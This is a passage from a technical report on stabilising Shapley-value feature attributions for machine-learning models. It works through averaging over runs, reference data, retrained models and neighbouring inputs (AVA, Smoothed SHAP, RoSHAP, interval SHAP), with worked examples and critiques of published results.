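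A smoother model therefore gives steadier explanations without any averaging, but this only helps someone who can still retrain the model. For a model already in use, the bound is mainly useful for detecting changes that the model alone cannot explain. If an attribution moves further than the bound allows, the excess must come from sampling or from a change in the reference data. A smaller movement could come from these sources or from the model, and the bound is so loose that most movements will fall below it. Computing $L$ for a realistic network is also computationally demanding. Repeating the attribution on the unchanged input takes less computation and is more informative, because any variation between runs is unrelated to the model's response to the input, and averaging over runs can remove it.

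## Averaging over repeated runs, reference points and retrained models

Averaging several attributions of one input is the mildest way to stabilise an explanation, because the input stays the same and only the computation, the reference data or the model varies. How much the average helps depends on whether that variation is random and on which model the user wants to understand.

Suppose each run of an explainer returns the correct attribution plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of $n$ runs has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If one run has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 0.2/4 = 0.05, and halving that to 0.025 takes 64 runs.

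The runs have to be independent for this to work. If every pair of runs has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With $\rho=0.25$, sixteen runs only reduce the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.11, and no number of runs gets it below 0.1. Runs are correlated if, for example, they draw new feature subsets each time but share one random sample of reference rows. Their average then approaches the attribution for that sample and not the one for the full data.

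Averaging does not reduce a systematic error, which is the same in every run. If the explainer is off by $b$ on average, the mean squared error after $n$ runs is $b^2+\sigma^2/n$. For example, the model $2x_1+3x_1x_2$ can be explained at (1, 1) with the two reference points (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the software replaces these points with their centre, (0.5, 0.5), the attribution is (2.125, 1.125), but the marginal attribution for the two points is (1.75, 0.75). A thousand runs would all give the same attribution, 0.375 too high in both entries.

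### Averaging over reference points

This error arises because the software averages the reference points before running the model instead of averaging the results afterwards. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, point out that DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, originally did the same, using the mean input as its only reference. They prove that the correct procedure is to compute one attribution for each reference point and average the attributions.

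The proof is short. Let $b_1,\dots,b_m$ be the reference points and $w_S$ the Shapley weight of subset $S$, and write $f(x_S,b_k)$ for the output when the features outside $S$ come from $b_k$. Under the marginal option, $v(S)$ is the mean of $f(x_S,b_k)$ over $k$, so

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_i&=\sum_S w_S\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}},b_k)-f(x_S,b_k)\big]\\&=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\underbrace{\sum_S w_S\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}},b_k)-f(x_S,b_k)\big]}_{\text{attribution against }b_k\text{ alone}}.\end{aligned}$$

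The equality follows from swapping two finite sums, and it is exact for a fixed list of reference points. If the points are a random sample from a larger population, the average converges to the attribution for the whole population as the sample grows. The swap fails under the conditional option because the relevant reference points change with $S$.

Averaging sixteen runs with 100 reference rows each therefore gives the same result as one run with all 1,600 rows, if each run evaluates every feature subset. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common in the population, the share of (0, 0) in a random sample of 100 rows has a standard deviation of 0.05. The attribution of feature 1 is 3.5 times that share, so its standard deviation is 0.175. With 1,600 rows, the standard deviation of the attribution is 0.044.

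Averaging preserves completeness. Each attribution sums to $f(x)-f(b_k)$, so their average sums to the prediction minus the mean reference prediction. More generally, a convex combination with weights $w_k$ sums to $f(x)-\sum_k w_k f(b_k)$. In the example, the total is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. But a completeness check can't detect a badly chosen reference, since the attribution against the centre is also complete. The output at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), is 1.75, and the attribution sums to 5 − 1.75 = 3.25.

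Chen, Lundberg and Lee illustrate the bias of a single reference with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When the reference was an all-black image, dark regions got low attributions because replacing a dark pixel with a black one hardly changes the input. With 1,000 random reference images, dark regions also received sensible attributions, though the evidence is a visual comparison of a few images. The choice of reference population still matters. In their mortality model, a 67-year-old man's age and sex are the main factors in the explanation when he is compared with the general population, but not when he is compared with men over 60.

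### How much reruns disagree in practice

Hwang and colleagues measured how much variation there is to remove. They used separate random seeds for training the model and drawing the reference rows, and varied one at a time. Each setting used 100 reference rows and five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations for each input. They did this for five types of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables.

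Two runs counted as disagreeing a lot if the distance between them exceeded the typical distance between randomly generated explanations. For Euclidean distance, the random explanations divide a fixed total among the features. For rankings, they are random perturbations of one shared order. By Euclidean distance, the share of pairs that exceeded the random level rounds to 0% throughout. But for FT-Transformer, the top three features differed by more than the random level in 24% to 49% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Near ties can explain this contrast, since a small change in attributions can reorder features that are almost tied.

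The highest share came from Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset with 45,000 rows, where even the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues also identified a consensus leader for each input, defined as the feature with the largest mean absolute attribution over the five runs. A single run ranked that feature first in only 70.2% of cases, compared with 96–97% on the two small datasets. The true disagreement is probably somewhat larger, because each run also contributes to the consensus. The budget covers every feature subset on this dataset, so the variation should come from the reference rows.

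Choosing the rows more carefully helps a little. CTE ("compress then explain"), which selects rows that together resemble the full data, lowered the disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% of pairs. Cluster centres introduce systematic error, as in the example. For decision trees on the same dataset, 89% of explanations based on cluster centres differed from the full-data explanation by more than the random level in their top three features, compared with 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE.

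Confident predictions can still have unstable explanations. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, they had more rank disagreement than uncertain predictions for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this happens when the attributions are all small and therefore close together.

They recommend reporting the distribution over several runs but do not test how well an average performs. The computing time is manageable for individual cases. One configuration took about 24 hours for 9,000 inputs on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, sixteen runs take under three minutes for one rejected applicant and sixteen days for all 9,000 inputs.

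### Averaging over retrained models

Now let the model vary. Suppose training has produced models $f_1,\dots,f_K$, and let $\bar f$ be the model that outputs their average. With the same input and the same reference distribution $q$, the value function of $\bar f$ is

$$\bar v(S)=\mathbb E_q\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K f_k(x_S,X_{\bar S})\Big]=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K v_k(S),$$

and because the Shapley value is linear in the value function,

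$$\phi(\bar f)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\phi(f_k).$$

For a single prediction, then, averaging the models and explaining the result gives the same attributions as explaining each model and averaging the explanations. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the models $5x_1$ and $2x_1+3x_1x_2$ have attributions (5, 0) and (3.5, 1.5), which average to (4.25, 0.75). The average of the two models is $3.5x_1+1.5x_1x_2$, whose attributions are also 3.5 + 0.75 = 4.25 for feature 1 and 0.75 for feature 2.

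If each model has its own reference data, such as its training rows, the averaged explanation no longer explains $\bar f$ relative to any single reference distribution. The ensemble must also average the same outputs that the attributions explain. Many explainers work with log-odds, while ensembles often average probabilities. For example, two models with predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 have log-odds of 0 and 2.20. The mean of these log-odds is 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75, but the mean probability is 0.7, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. Averaged log-odds attributions would therefore add up to a different prediction from the ensemble's. An ensemble that decides by majority vote has the same problem.

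### When the order of averaging matters

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that averaging the models first is better. This doesn't contradict the result above, because they study a different quantity: how much a feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole population. Their main measure, LOCO (leave one covariate out), trains a second model without feature $j$ and takes the increase in expected loss,

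$$\psi(j)=R(f^{-j})-R(f).$$

The loss is usually a squared error or another non-linear function, and so the two orders give different answers.

Suppose the true outcome is 5, and the best possible model predicts 5 with feature $j$ and 2 without it. The feature's true importance, measured as the reduction in squared error, is 9 − 0 = 9. Two trained models predict 4 and 6 with the feature, and both predict 2 without it. Each gives an importance of 9 − 1 = 8, so the average importance is also 8. Averaging the models' predictions first gives 5 with the feature and 2 without it, and so the correct importance of 9. But if the models instead predict 1 and 3 without the feature, their squared errors are 16 and 4, and the average importance is (15 + 3)/2 = 9. Averaging the predictions first also gives 9. The two methods now agree because the extra error of the models with the feature cancels that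 of the models without it.

Paillard and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\mathcal E$ be a model's excess risk, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model. With $n$ observations, the error of the estimated importance is

$$\psi_n(j)-\psi_\star(j)=\mathcal E^{-j}-\mathcal E+O_P(n^{-1/2}),$$

where the last term comes from testing on finite data. Earlier theory assumed that excess risk vanishes faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Paillard and colleagues consider this unrealistic for neural networks and forests with many features, so for them the excess risk dominates. Averaging the importances of separate models leaves each model's excess risk as it was. Averaging the predictions reduces it, since for a convex loss the averaged model is at least as good as its members are on average.

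For squared error, they also derive the size of the gain. If the outputs of $B$ models have correlation $\rho$, averaging the models first should multiply the error by $\rho+(1-\rho)/B$, apart from the test-data term. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 0.55. However, the derivation depends on a condition that the proof does not establish. Excess risk consists of squared bias and variance, and averaging models reduces only the variance. If the models with and without feature $j$ differ in squared bias, averaging leaves that difference unchanged. It can even have the opposite sign to the difference in variance, in which case averaging the importances may be more accurate.

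In experiments by Paillard and colleagues, averaging the models first worked better. They used three standard test functions with twenty features, small neural networks and 512 observations, and repeated everything 100 times. On all three functions, the averaged model gave more accurate LOCO values and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. They also tested SAGE, which divides a model's accuracy among the features by the Shapley formula, on one of the functions, with similar results. The gain was larger when each model was trained on its own resample of the data than when only the random starting weights differed. For permutation-type measures, which evaluate one model on original and scrambled inputs, the theory predicts little difference because the excess risk appears in both evaluations and cancels. The experiments with conditional permutation confirmed this.

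They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The average of ten tree ensembles explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical one of the ten. Two proteins known to be related to insulin and fat mass had clearly positive importance in the averaged model, but when their importances were averaged across the ten models instead, the error bars largely overlapped with zero. The ten models had deliberately different settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, so some of them may have been poor, which would favour the averaged model. The true importances are also unknown.

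### Ranking features over many bootstrap runs

Ordinary SHAP values become non-linear as soon as someone takes their absolute size. If retraining changes a feature's attribution from 0.3 to −0.3, the averaged model gives it 0, but the average absolute attribution is 0.3. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, take absolute values first. They draw a bootstrap sample (rows drawn at random with replacement), train a model on it, compute SHAP values for the rows left out, and add up the absolute values for each feature $j$. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of totals $U_j$, which they summarise as

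$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the non-zero totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. The score is the product of activity ($1-P_{0j}$), strength ($m_j$) and stability ($m_j/s_j$). A feature that is always active, with a median of 10, scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2 and 20 if it is 5. An always-active feature with a median of only 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 80, so a weak but very steady feature can outrank a strong one. The scores have no sign and do not sum to a prediction. They can help select features for a dataset, but they don't explain individual predictions, such as why one applicant was rejected.

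Xiang and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, of which ten carried real information.

| Method | Model fits | Real features in the top 12 | Lowest rank of a real feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP | 1,000 | 8 | 85 |
| RoSHAP | 10 | 8 | 317 |
| SHAP | 1 | 5 | 670 |
| LIME | 1 | 6 | 999 |

The paper's text counts four real features for the single SHAP run, but its table lists five. The single run gave the strongest feature an importance of zero, which shows the danger of relying on one trained model. The simulation doesn't compare the formula with a plain average over the same bootstrap runs, so it is unclear how much the formula contributes.

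If the totals are approximately normal, ten runs can replace a thousand, because the mean and standard deviation are enough to describe the distribution. Xiang and colleagues prove normality for large datasets, assuming that the attributions of different rows are independent and that no small group of rows dominates the total. Independence is doubtful because all rows in a run share one model, and if that model doesn't use a feature, the feature's attribution is zero in every row. Their leukaemia dataset is also not large, with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. On their molecule data, models using the features RoSHAP selected predicted about as well as models using features chosen by other methods.

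### Averaging across different kinds of model

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, average over three families of models rather than retrained copies of one model: nearest neighbours (which classify an input by its most similar training examples), random forests and neural networks. Each family has its own attribution method, so the average mixes methods as well as models. They scale every attribution to unit length, reverse its sign if the model predicts the other class, and take the plain average. Bhatt and colleagues also combine different attribution methods, but they learn how to combine them instead of using equal weights.

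Vascotto and colleagues measured stability as the rank correlation, in per cent, between an input's attributions and those of slightly changed versions of it. The column of means was calculated for this report from their figures.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Neural network | Mean of the three | Averaged attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
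| Bank | 52.3 | 73.5 | 78.7 | 68.2 | 65.8 |
| HELOC | 71.0 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Cancer | 83.3 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 84.9 |
| White wine | 69.6 | 66.6 | 93.0 | 76.4 | 66.7 |

On all five datasets, the averaged attribution is less stable than the three models' individual attributions are on average. The test of the averaged attribution was, if anything, easier, because it left out changed inputs for which any of the three models switched its prediction. One likely reason for the lower stability is that the models' disagreements cancel, which leaves the features they disagree on with averages near zero, where a small change is enough to reorder them.

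Averaging can also hide a feature's relevance, because attributions with opposite signs cancel. Vascotto and colleagues point out that if two models give a feature $\nu$ and the third gives it $-2\nu$, the average is zero even though every model treats the feature as relevant. They left SHAP out of the mixture because its stability on the neural network was only 9% to 36%. Some of that instability may have been sampling error, which repeated runs on the same input could have reduced.

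### Reporting a range instead of one number

An average is a good summary if the attributions scatter around one value, but attributions from different kinds of model can form separate groups. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that predicted the same class, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. One reason is that a linear model's attribution for a feature depends only on that feature's value, so it cannot reflect interactions. Two models that predict the same class can also give it different probabilities, so the paired models need not be the same function.

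Suppose eight of sixteen models have the attribution (5, 0) and the other eight have (3.5, 1.5). The average, (4.25, 0.75), matches none of them. The standard error of the first entry is about 0.19 and shrinks as models are added, but the two groups remain 1.5 apart in that entry. A user who sees only the average and its standard error would conclude that the explanation is precise.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, report an interval for each attribution. A decision tree sends every input to a leaf, and the leaf's output is the share of its training examples that belong to the target class. If a leaf has $N$ examples, $n$ of them in that class, and we add $m$ examples of unknown class, its output can lie anywhere between

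$$\frac{n}{N+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n+m}{N+m}.$$

If a leaf has 20 positive examples out of 60, one extra example would change the proportion of positives from 0.333 to either 0.328 or 0.344. If it has 2 out of 6, one extra example would change the proportion from 0.333 to either 0.286 or 0.429.

The user chooses only the total number of extra examples. With the tree's splits and the reference data fixed, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. The upper end of the interval uses the highest possible output for leaves with positive weights and the lowest for leaves with negative weights. The algorithm then places the extra examples one at a time, each in the leaf where it moves the attribution most. This finds the widest interval because each further example in a leaf has a smaller effect than the one before. A second version averages the endpoints over random placements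 and gives narrower intervals.

With two extra examples, a patient whom the tree classified as non-diabetic had the following attributions. They are shown as absolute values because all three features counted against diabetes.

| Feature | Attribution | Worst-case interval | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133–0.141 | 0.135–0.138 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122–0.135 | 0.128–0.131 |
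| Age | 0.059 | 0.053–0.073 | 0.057–0.060 |

In the worst case, the order of glucose and body mass index is uncertain, but both stay well ahead of age. Knowing this is more useful to a doctor than a strict ranking. But overlapping intervals don't prove that the order can change, because the extremes of the two intervals may require different leaf outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest computing an interval for the difference between two attributions, since that difference is also a weighted sum of leaf outputs.

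These intervals can be far too narrow if the model will be retrained, because they keep the tree's splits fixed. New training data may lead to different splits and give weight to other features. Accounting for this requires retraining the model several times and showing the individual attributions, or at least their range, next to the average.

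## Averaging the Shapley values of similar inputs

The averages described so far keep the input fixed, so they cannot help when two nearly identical applicants have different exact attributions. Averaging over similar inputs can help, because the two applicants' explanations are then averages over mostly the same inputs. But the result describes a group of inputs, and the user asked about only one. The size of the resulting error depends on the inputs chosen and their weights.

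### AVA step by step

The 2020 version of AVA by Bhatt and colleagues needs a trained model, its training data, a distance $\rho$ between inputs, and the number of neighbours $k$. It explains an input $x$ in four steps.

1. Find the $k$ training points closest to $x$. Call this set $N_k(x)$.
2. Compute the Shapley attribution $\phi(z)$ of each neighbour $z$.
3. Give each neighbour the weight $1/\rho(x,z)$, so that closer points count for more.
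4. Add up the weighted attributions and divide by the total weight.

$$\phi_{\text{AVA}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\phi(z)/\rho(x,z)}{\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}1/\rho(x,z)}$$

Take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+3x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) again, and suppose that the two training points closest to (1, 1) are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). Their distances are 0.5 and 1, so their inverse distances are 2 and 1, which normalize to weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

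| | Weight | Output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour (1, 0.5) | 2/3 | 3.5 | (2.75, 0.75) |
| Neighbour (2, 1) | 1/3 | 10 | (7, 3) |
| AVA (weighted average) | | 5.667 | (4.167, 1.5) |
| Exact values at (1, 1) | | 5 | (3.5, 1.5) |

The division in step 4 corrects a slip in the paper. Bhatt and colleagues want the weights to sum to one, which requires dividing by the total inverse distance, but their formula multiplies by it, in the published version too. In the example, the sum before division is (12.5, 4.5) and the total inverse distance is 3. Multiplying gives (37.5, 13.5), which is nine times too large. The experiments probably used division, because multiplication is hard to reconcile with the low sensitivities in the results. On Iris, a single neighbour at a distance of 0.3 would make the multiplied attribution eleven times too large.

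The definition also doesn't cover an $x$ that coincides with a training point, since the inverse of a zero distance is undefined. The natural rule is to use that point's own attribution, because the point's share of the weight approaches one as $x$ approaches it. Adding a small constant to every distance also avoids the division by zero, but it slightly changes the weights everywhere.

Bhatt and colleagues scale attributions to unit length in their experiments, so a neighbour with a small attribution counts as much as one with a large attribution at the same distance. In the example, this scaling gives (0.95, 0.31) and lowers feature 2's share from 26% to 24%, further from its 30% share in the exact attribution.

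### Neighbours chosen by influence

In the 2019 version of AVA, Bhatt and colleagues select and weight the $k$ training examples by their influence on the model's loss at $x$ instead of their distance. The influence of an example $z$ is

$$\rho_z=\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathcal L\big(\hat f_{\epsilon,z},\,x\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0},$$

where $\hat f_{\epsilon,z}$ is the model that training would produce if $z$ had slightly more weight, by an amount $\epsilon$. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so they rely on an approximation that Koh and Liang published in 2017.

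Influence comes from the model itself, so nobody has to decide what makes two patients or applicants similar. But an influential example can be very different from $x$, such as an outlier that shifts the whole model. Also, the loss depends on the true outcome, which is not yet known for a new applicant, so in practice the predicted outcome would have to be used instead.

The formula also has a problem with signs. Giving more weight to an example with a positive $\rho_z$ raises the loss at $x$, so the examples with the largest values make this prediction worse. Examples that support the prediction have negative values, but the paper treats all influences as non-negative. The experiments may have used absolute values or the opposite sign, and this choice could affect the results.

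### A Shapley value, but of a different game

Bhatt and colleagues correctly prove that AVA's output is a vector of Shapley values. The corresponding value function is an average of the neighbours' value functions, with each neighbour $z$ weighted by its share $w_z$ of the total weight. In the example, this average differs from the input's own value function.

| Known features | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | Blend | Input (1, 1) |
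|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 4 | 2.667 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 3.5 | 10 | 5.667 | 5 |

Every vector is the Shapley value of *some* game. For any numbers $a_1,\dots,a_d$, the value function $v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}a_i$ has the Shapley value $(a_1,\dots,a_d)$. Even an absurd attribution like (100, −7) is the Shapley value of the game with $v(\{1\})=100$, $v(\{2\})=-7$ and $v(\{1,2\})=93$. A Shapley attribution is therefore informative only because its value function comes from the model at the input in question.

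One consequence is that AVA loses completeness. Its attributions sum to the weighted average of the neighbours' outputs minus the reference output, so they miss the required total by

$$\sum_z w_z f(z)-f(x).$$

In the example, the gap is 5.667 − 5 = 0.667. The gap is easy to compute and useful as a warning, because a large gap shows that the model behaves differently at the neighbours than at the input. But the attribution can be wrong even when the gap is zero. If the only neighbour of (1, 1) is (1.25, 2/3), where the output is also 5, the total is correct but the attribution is (3.75, 1.25) instead of (3.5, 1.5).

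AVA also never runs the model on $x$. It averages the neighbours' attributions, using weights determined by their distances from $x$. If someone changed the model so that it rejected every applicant within 0.1 of (1, 1), AVA's explanation at (1, 1) would stay the same, because none of the inputs it evaluates lie in that region. An applicant whom the model treats as an exception would get the explanation for people it treats normally, even though she is the kind of applicant who most needs her own.

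### The jump between neighbourhoods

Bhatt and colleagues also conclude that AVA must be less sensitive than SHAP because it is a weighted average, but the result they rely on covers only fixed weights. An average with fixed weights is at most as sensitive, on average, as its components. AVA's weights change with the input, and because the neighbours' attributions are fixed vectors, all of the change in AVA comes from changes in the weights and in the set of neighbours.

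This can make AVA far more sensitive than SHAP. Let $f(x)=x^2$ with baseline 0, so the single feature's attribution is also $x^2$. Suppose the training points are 0 and 2 and $k=1$. At $x=0.99$ the nearest point is 0, with an attribution of 0. At $x=1.01$ the nearest point is 2, with an attribution of 4. The exact attribution changes by 0.04 between these inputs, while AVA changes by 4. As the two inputs approach 1 from opposite sides, the exact change shrinks towards zero, but AVA's change stays at 4.

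AVA satisfies neither of the two stability axioms that Sarpong and Commey list. Continuity requires the attribution not to jump as the input changes, and the stricter Lipschitz condition requires it to change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.

A larger $k$ makes the jumps smaller. When one training point replaces another as the $k$-th nearest, both are equally far from $x$ and would have the same weight, so AVA jumps by that weight times the difference between their attributions. The weight is at most $1/k$, because the farthest neighbour has the smallest weight. With ten neighbours, a single replacement moves the attribution by at most a tenth of that difference. The jumps disappear if every training point is a neighbour, but then the average includes very dissimilar inputs.

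### What the 2020 experiments found for AVA

In the experiments, AVA had lower sensitivity than SHAP on all three datasets. Bhatt and colleagues set the radius to 1 for Adult, 0.3 for Iris and 10 for MIMIC after looking at the average distance between points.

| | Adult | Iris | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity, SHAP | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.25 | 0.47 ± 0.12 |
| Average sensitivity, AVA | 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.13 ± 0.18 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
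| Maximum sensitivity, SHAP | 0.68 ± 0.13 | 1.20 ± 0.36 | 0.83 ± 0.17 |
| Maximum sensitivity, AVA | 0.52 ± 0.11 | 1.18 ± 0.28 | 0.72 ± 0.22 |
| Complexity, SHAP | 1.94 ± 0.26 | 1.36 ± 0.36 | 2.33 ± 0.23 |
| Complexity, AVA | 1.93 ± 0.24 | 1.24 ± 0.32 | 2.61 ± 0.29 |

Average sensitivity fell by 56% on Adult, 41% on Iris and 34% on MIMIC. Maximum sensitivity fell by 24%, 2% and 13%. One would expect the maximum to fall less if AVA smooths most small changes but occasionally jumps. The spreads are large, and Bhatt and colleagues don't explain whether they describe variation between inputs or between runs. Only two of the six reductions, average sensitivity on MIMIC and maximum sensitivity on Adult, exceed both spreads. An input-by-input comparison could still show a consistent advantage.

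The test's design may favour AVA, because it compares the explanation of a test input with the explanations of nearby training points. The paper doesn't specify how AVA explained the training points. If it used each point's own attribution, as the natural rule for zero distance implies, the test measures how far an average is from the attributions that went into it. In the example, the exact attribution at (1, 1) is on average 2.43 away from those of its two neighbours, and at most 3.81. AVA's attribution is on average 2.40 away and at most 3.21, so it does better on both measures although it is further from the correct attribution.

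On MIMIC, complexity rose from 2.33 to 2.61, equivalent to an increase from about 10 to about 14 equally important features out of 17. This can happen when different features dominate for different patients, because the average then includes all of them. The Iris figures don't fit the definition of complexity. With four features, complexity cannot exceed $\ln 4=1.386$, so values with a mean of 1.36 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.2, but the reported spread is 0.36. Bhatt and colleagues may have computed complexity over the attributions for several classes at once, or the spread may be something other than a standard deviation.

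The paper doesn't report the value of $k$ or any faithfulness score for AVA, even though faithfulness is one of the paper's three criteria. AVA may therefore have become more stable by describing the model less accurately.

### The recall tests from 2019

In their 2019 experiments, Bhatt and colleagues did try to measure accuracy. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree limited to $m$ features and treated those features as the correct answer. They measured recall, the percentage of these features that an explanation identified as important. They used $k=10$ and four types of model: two neural networks with different activation functions (sigmoid and ReLU), a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Each cell shows the recall of SHAP, followed by that of AVA based on SHAP.

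| Dataset | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78 / 81 | 76 / 82 | 78 / 80 | 77 / 81 | 50 |
| Communities | 58 / 61 | 59 / 71 | 41 / 34 | 33 / 50 | 45–51 |
| Diabetes | 40 / 50 | 22 / 49 | 27 / 29 | 30 / 31 | 24–25 |
| Iris | 89 / 91 | 64 / 72 | 80 / 86 | 95 / 85 | 50 |
| Titanic | 55 / 60 | 78 / 75 | 72 / 75 | 70 / 99 | 37 |

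AVA did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 20 was six percentage points. It did worse on Titanic with the ReLU network, on Communities with the support vector machine and on Iris with the nearest-neighbour classifier. The paper's claim that AVA "consistently outperforms or matches" the original methods is therefore wrong for SHAP. On Communities with the support vector machine, both methods did worse than choosing features at random.

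The statement is correct for integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. On this method, AVA won 19 comparisons and tied one, with an average gain of eleven points.

| Dataset | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 63 / 74 | 56 / 65 | 65 / 73 | 64 / 70 |
| Communities | 68 / 71 | 65 / 71 | 60 / 67 | 49 / 73 |
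| Diabetes | 47 / 50 | 39 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 33 / 50 |
| Iris | 64 / 67 | 18 / 24 | 62 / 70 | 18 / 26 |
| Titanic | 63 / 88 | 70 / 95 | 66 / 96 | 71 / 76 |

These gains are weak evidence that AVA explains individual predictions better. The features counted as correct come from a separate decision tree, and the model being tested may rely on others. The test also appears to use the same correct features for every input in a dataset. Averaging ten attributions gives more weight to features that matter for many inputs and less to a feature that matters for only one. This raises recall on such a test even if that one feature decided the prediction.

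### Smoothed SHAP

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, avoid the jumps by giving every data point some weight. Their Smoothed SHAP is

$$\phi^{\text{smooth}}_j(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\phi_j(x_i)}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)},\qquad K(x,x_i)=\exp\!\big(-\|x-x_i\|^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The kernel $K$ is 1 at zero distance and falls smoothly towards 0 at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$, so no point enters or leaves the average abruptly, and a distance of zero needs no special rule.

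For $f(x)=x^2$ with the data points 0 and 2, the table below shows how much each attribution changes between $x=0.99$ and $x=1.01$, and its value at $x=2$, which should be 4.

| Method | Change from 0.99 to 1.01 | Attribution at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.04 | 4 |
| AVA, $k=1$ | 4 | 4 |
| Smoothed SHAP, $\sigma=0.1$ | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Smoothed SHAP, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.32 | 4.00 |
| Smoothed SHAP, $\sigma=1$ | 0.08 | 3.93 |
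| Smoothed SHAP, $\sigma=2$ | 0.02 | 2.92 |

With a small bandwidth, Smoothed SHAP is nearly as abrupt as AVA. Only the largest of the four bandwidths makes it more stable than SHAP, but that bandwidth also makes the attribution at 2 more than a quarter too low.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues state a theorem that describes this pattern. If the model's output is bounded, the Smoothed SHAP values of two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. The upper bound on $L$ falls as $\sigma$ grows and goes to infinity as $\sigma$ goes to zero. However, the proof in their supplement mistakenly drops the cross term when squaring the triangle inequality. For three points spaced one unit apart on a line, this would give $2^2\le 1^2+1^2$, which is false.

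The conclusion still holds for bounded data, and a direct calculation gives an explicit constant. Differentiating the weights shows that the slope of $\phi^{\text{smooth}}_j$ in any direction is $2/\sigma^2$ times the weighted covariance between the attributions $\phi_j(x_i)$ and the positions of the points in that direction. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and a standard deviation is at most half the range. If the attributions of feature $j$ span a range $R$ and no two data points are more than $D$ apart, then

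$$L=\frac{RD}{2\sigma^2}$$

is large enough. In the example $R=4$ and $D=2$, so $L=4/\sigma^2$, which is exactly the slope at $x=1$. The slope of the exact attribution there is 2, and Smoothed SHAP is flatter only if $\sigma$ exceeds 1.41.

### Averaging over artificial inputs

One can average over all points in a ball around $x$, observed or not, instead of over other data points. This gives a guarantee that does not depend on where the data lie. When the input moves a little, the old and new balls overlap, and the shared part contributes equally to both averages. If no attribution vector is longer than $M$, the two averages differ by at most $M\,V_U/V_S$, where $V_S$ is the volume of a ball and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls.

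*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses these volumes to limit how far the attribution can turn. For an average attribution $h(x)$, its theorem puts the cosine of the angle between the old and the new attribution at no less than

$$\frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2+M^2V_U^2/V_S^2}}.$$

This formula is slightly too optimistic if attributions can have either sign, because it assumes a change at right angles to $h(x)$, and a change at another angle can turn the attribution further. For an attribution of length 1 and a change of length 0.5, the formula gives a cosine of 0.894, but the cosine can be as low as 0.866.

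Such a guarantee also doesn't mean the average is more stable than the original. Averaging $x^2$ over the interval from $x-r$ to $x+r$ gives $x^2+r^2/3$, which changes exactly as much as $x^2$ does when $x$ changes and is too high everywhere. Smoothing removes jumps and ripples narrower than the interval, but it leaves a steady trend unchanged.

### When the input itself is uncertain

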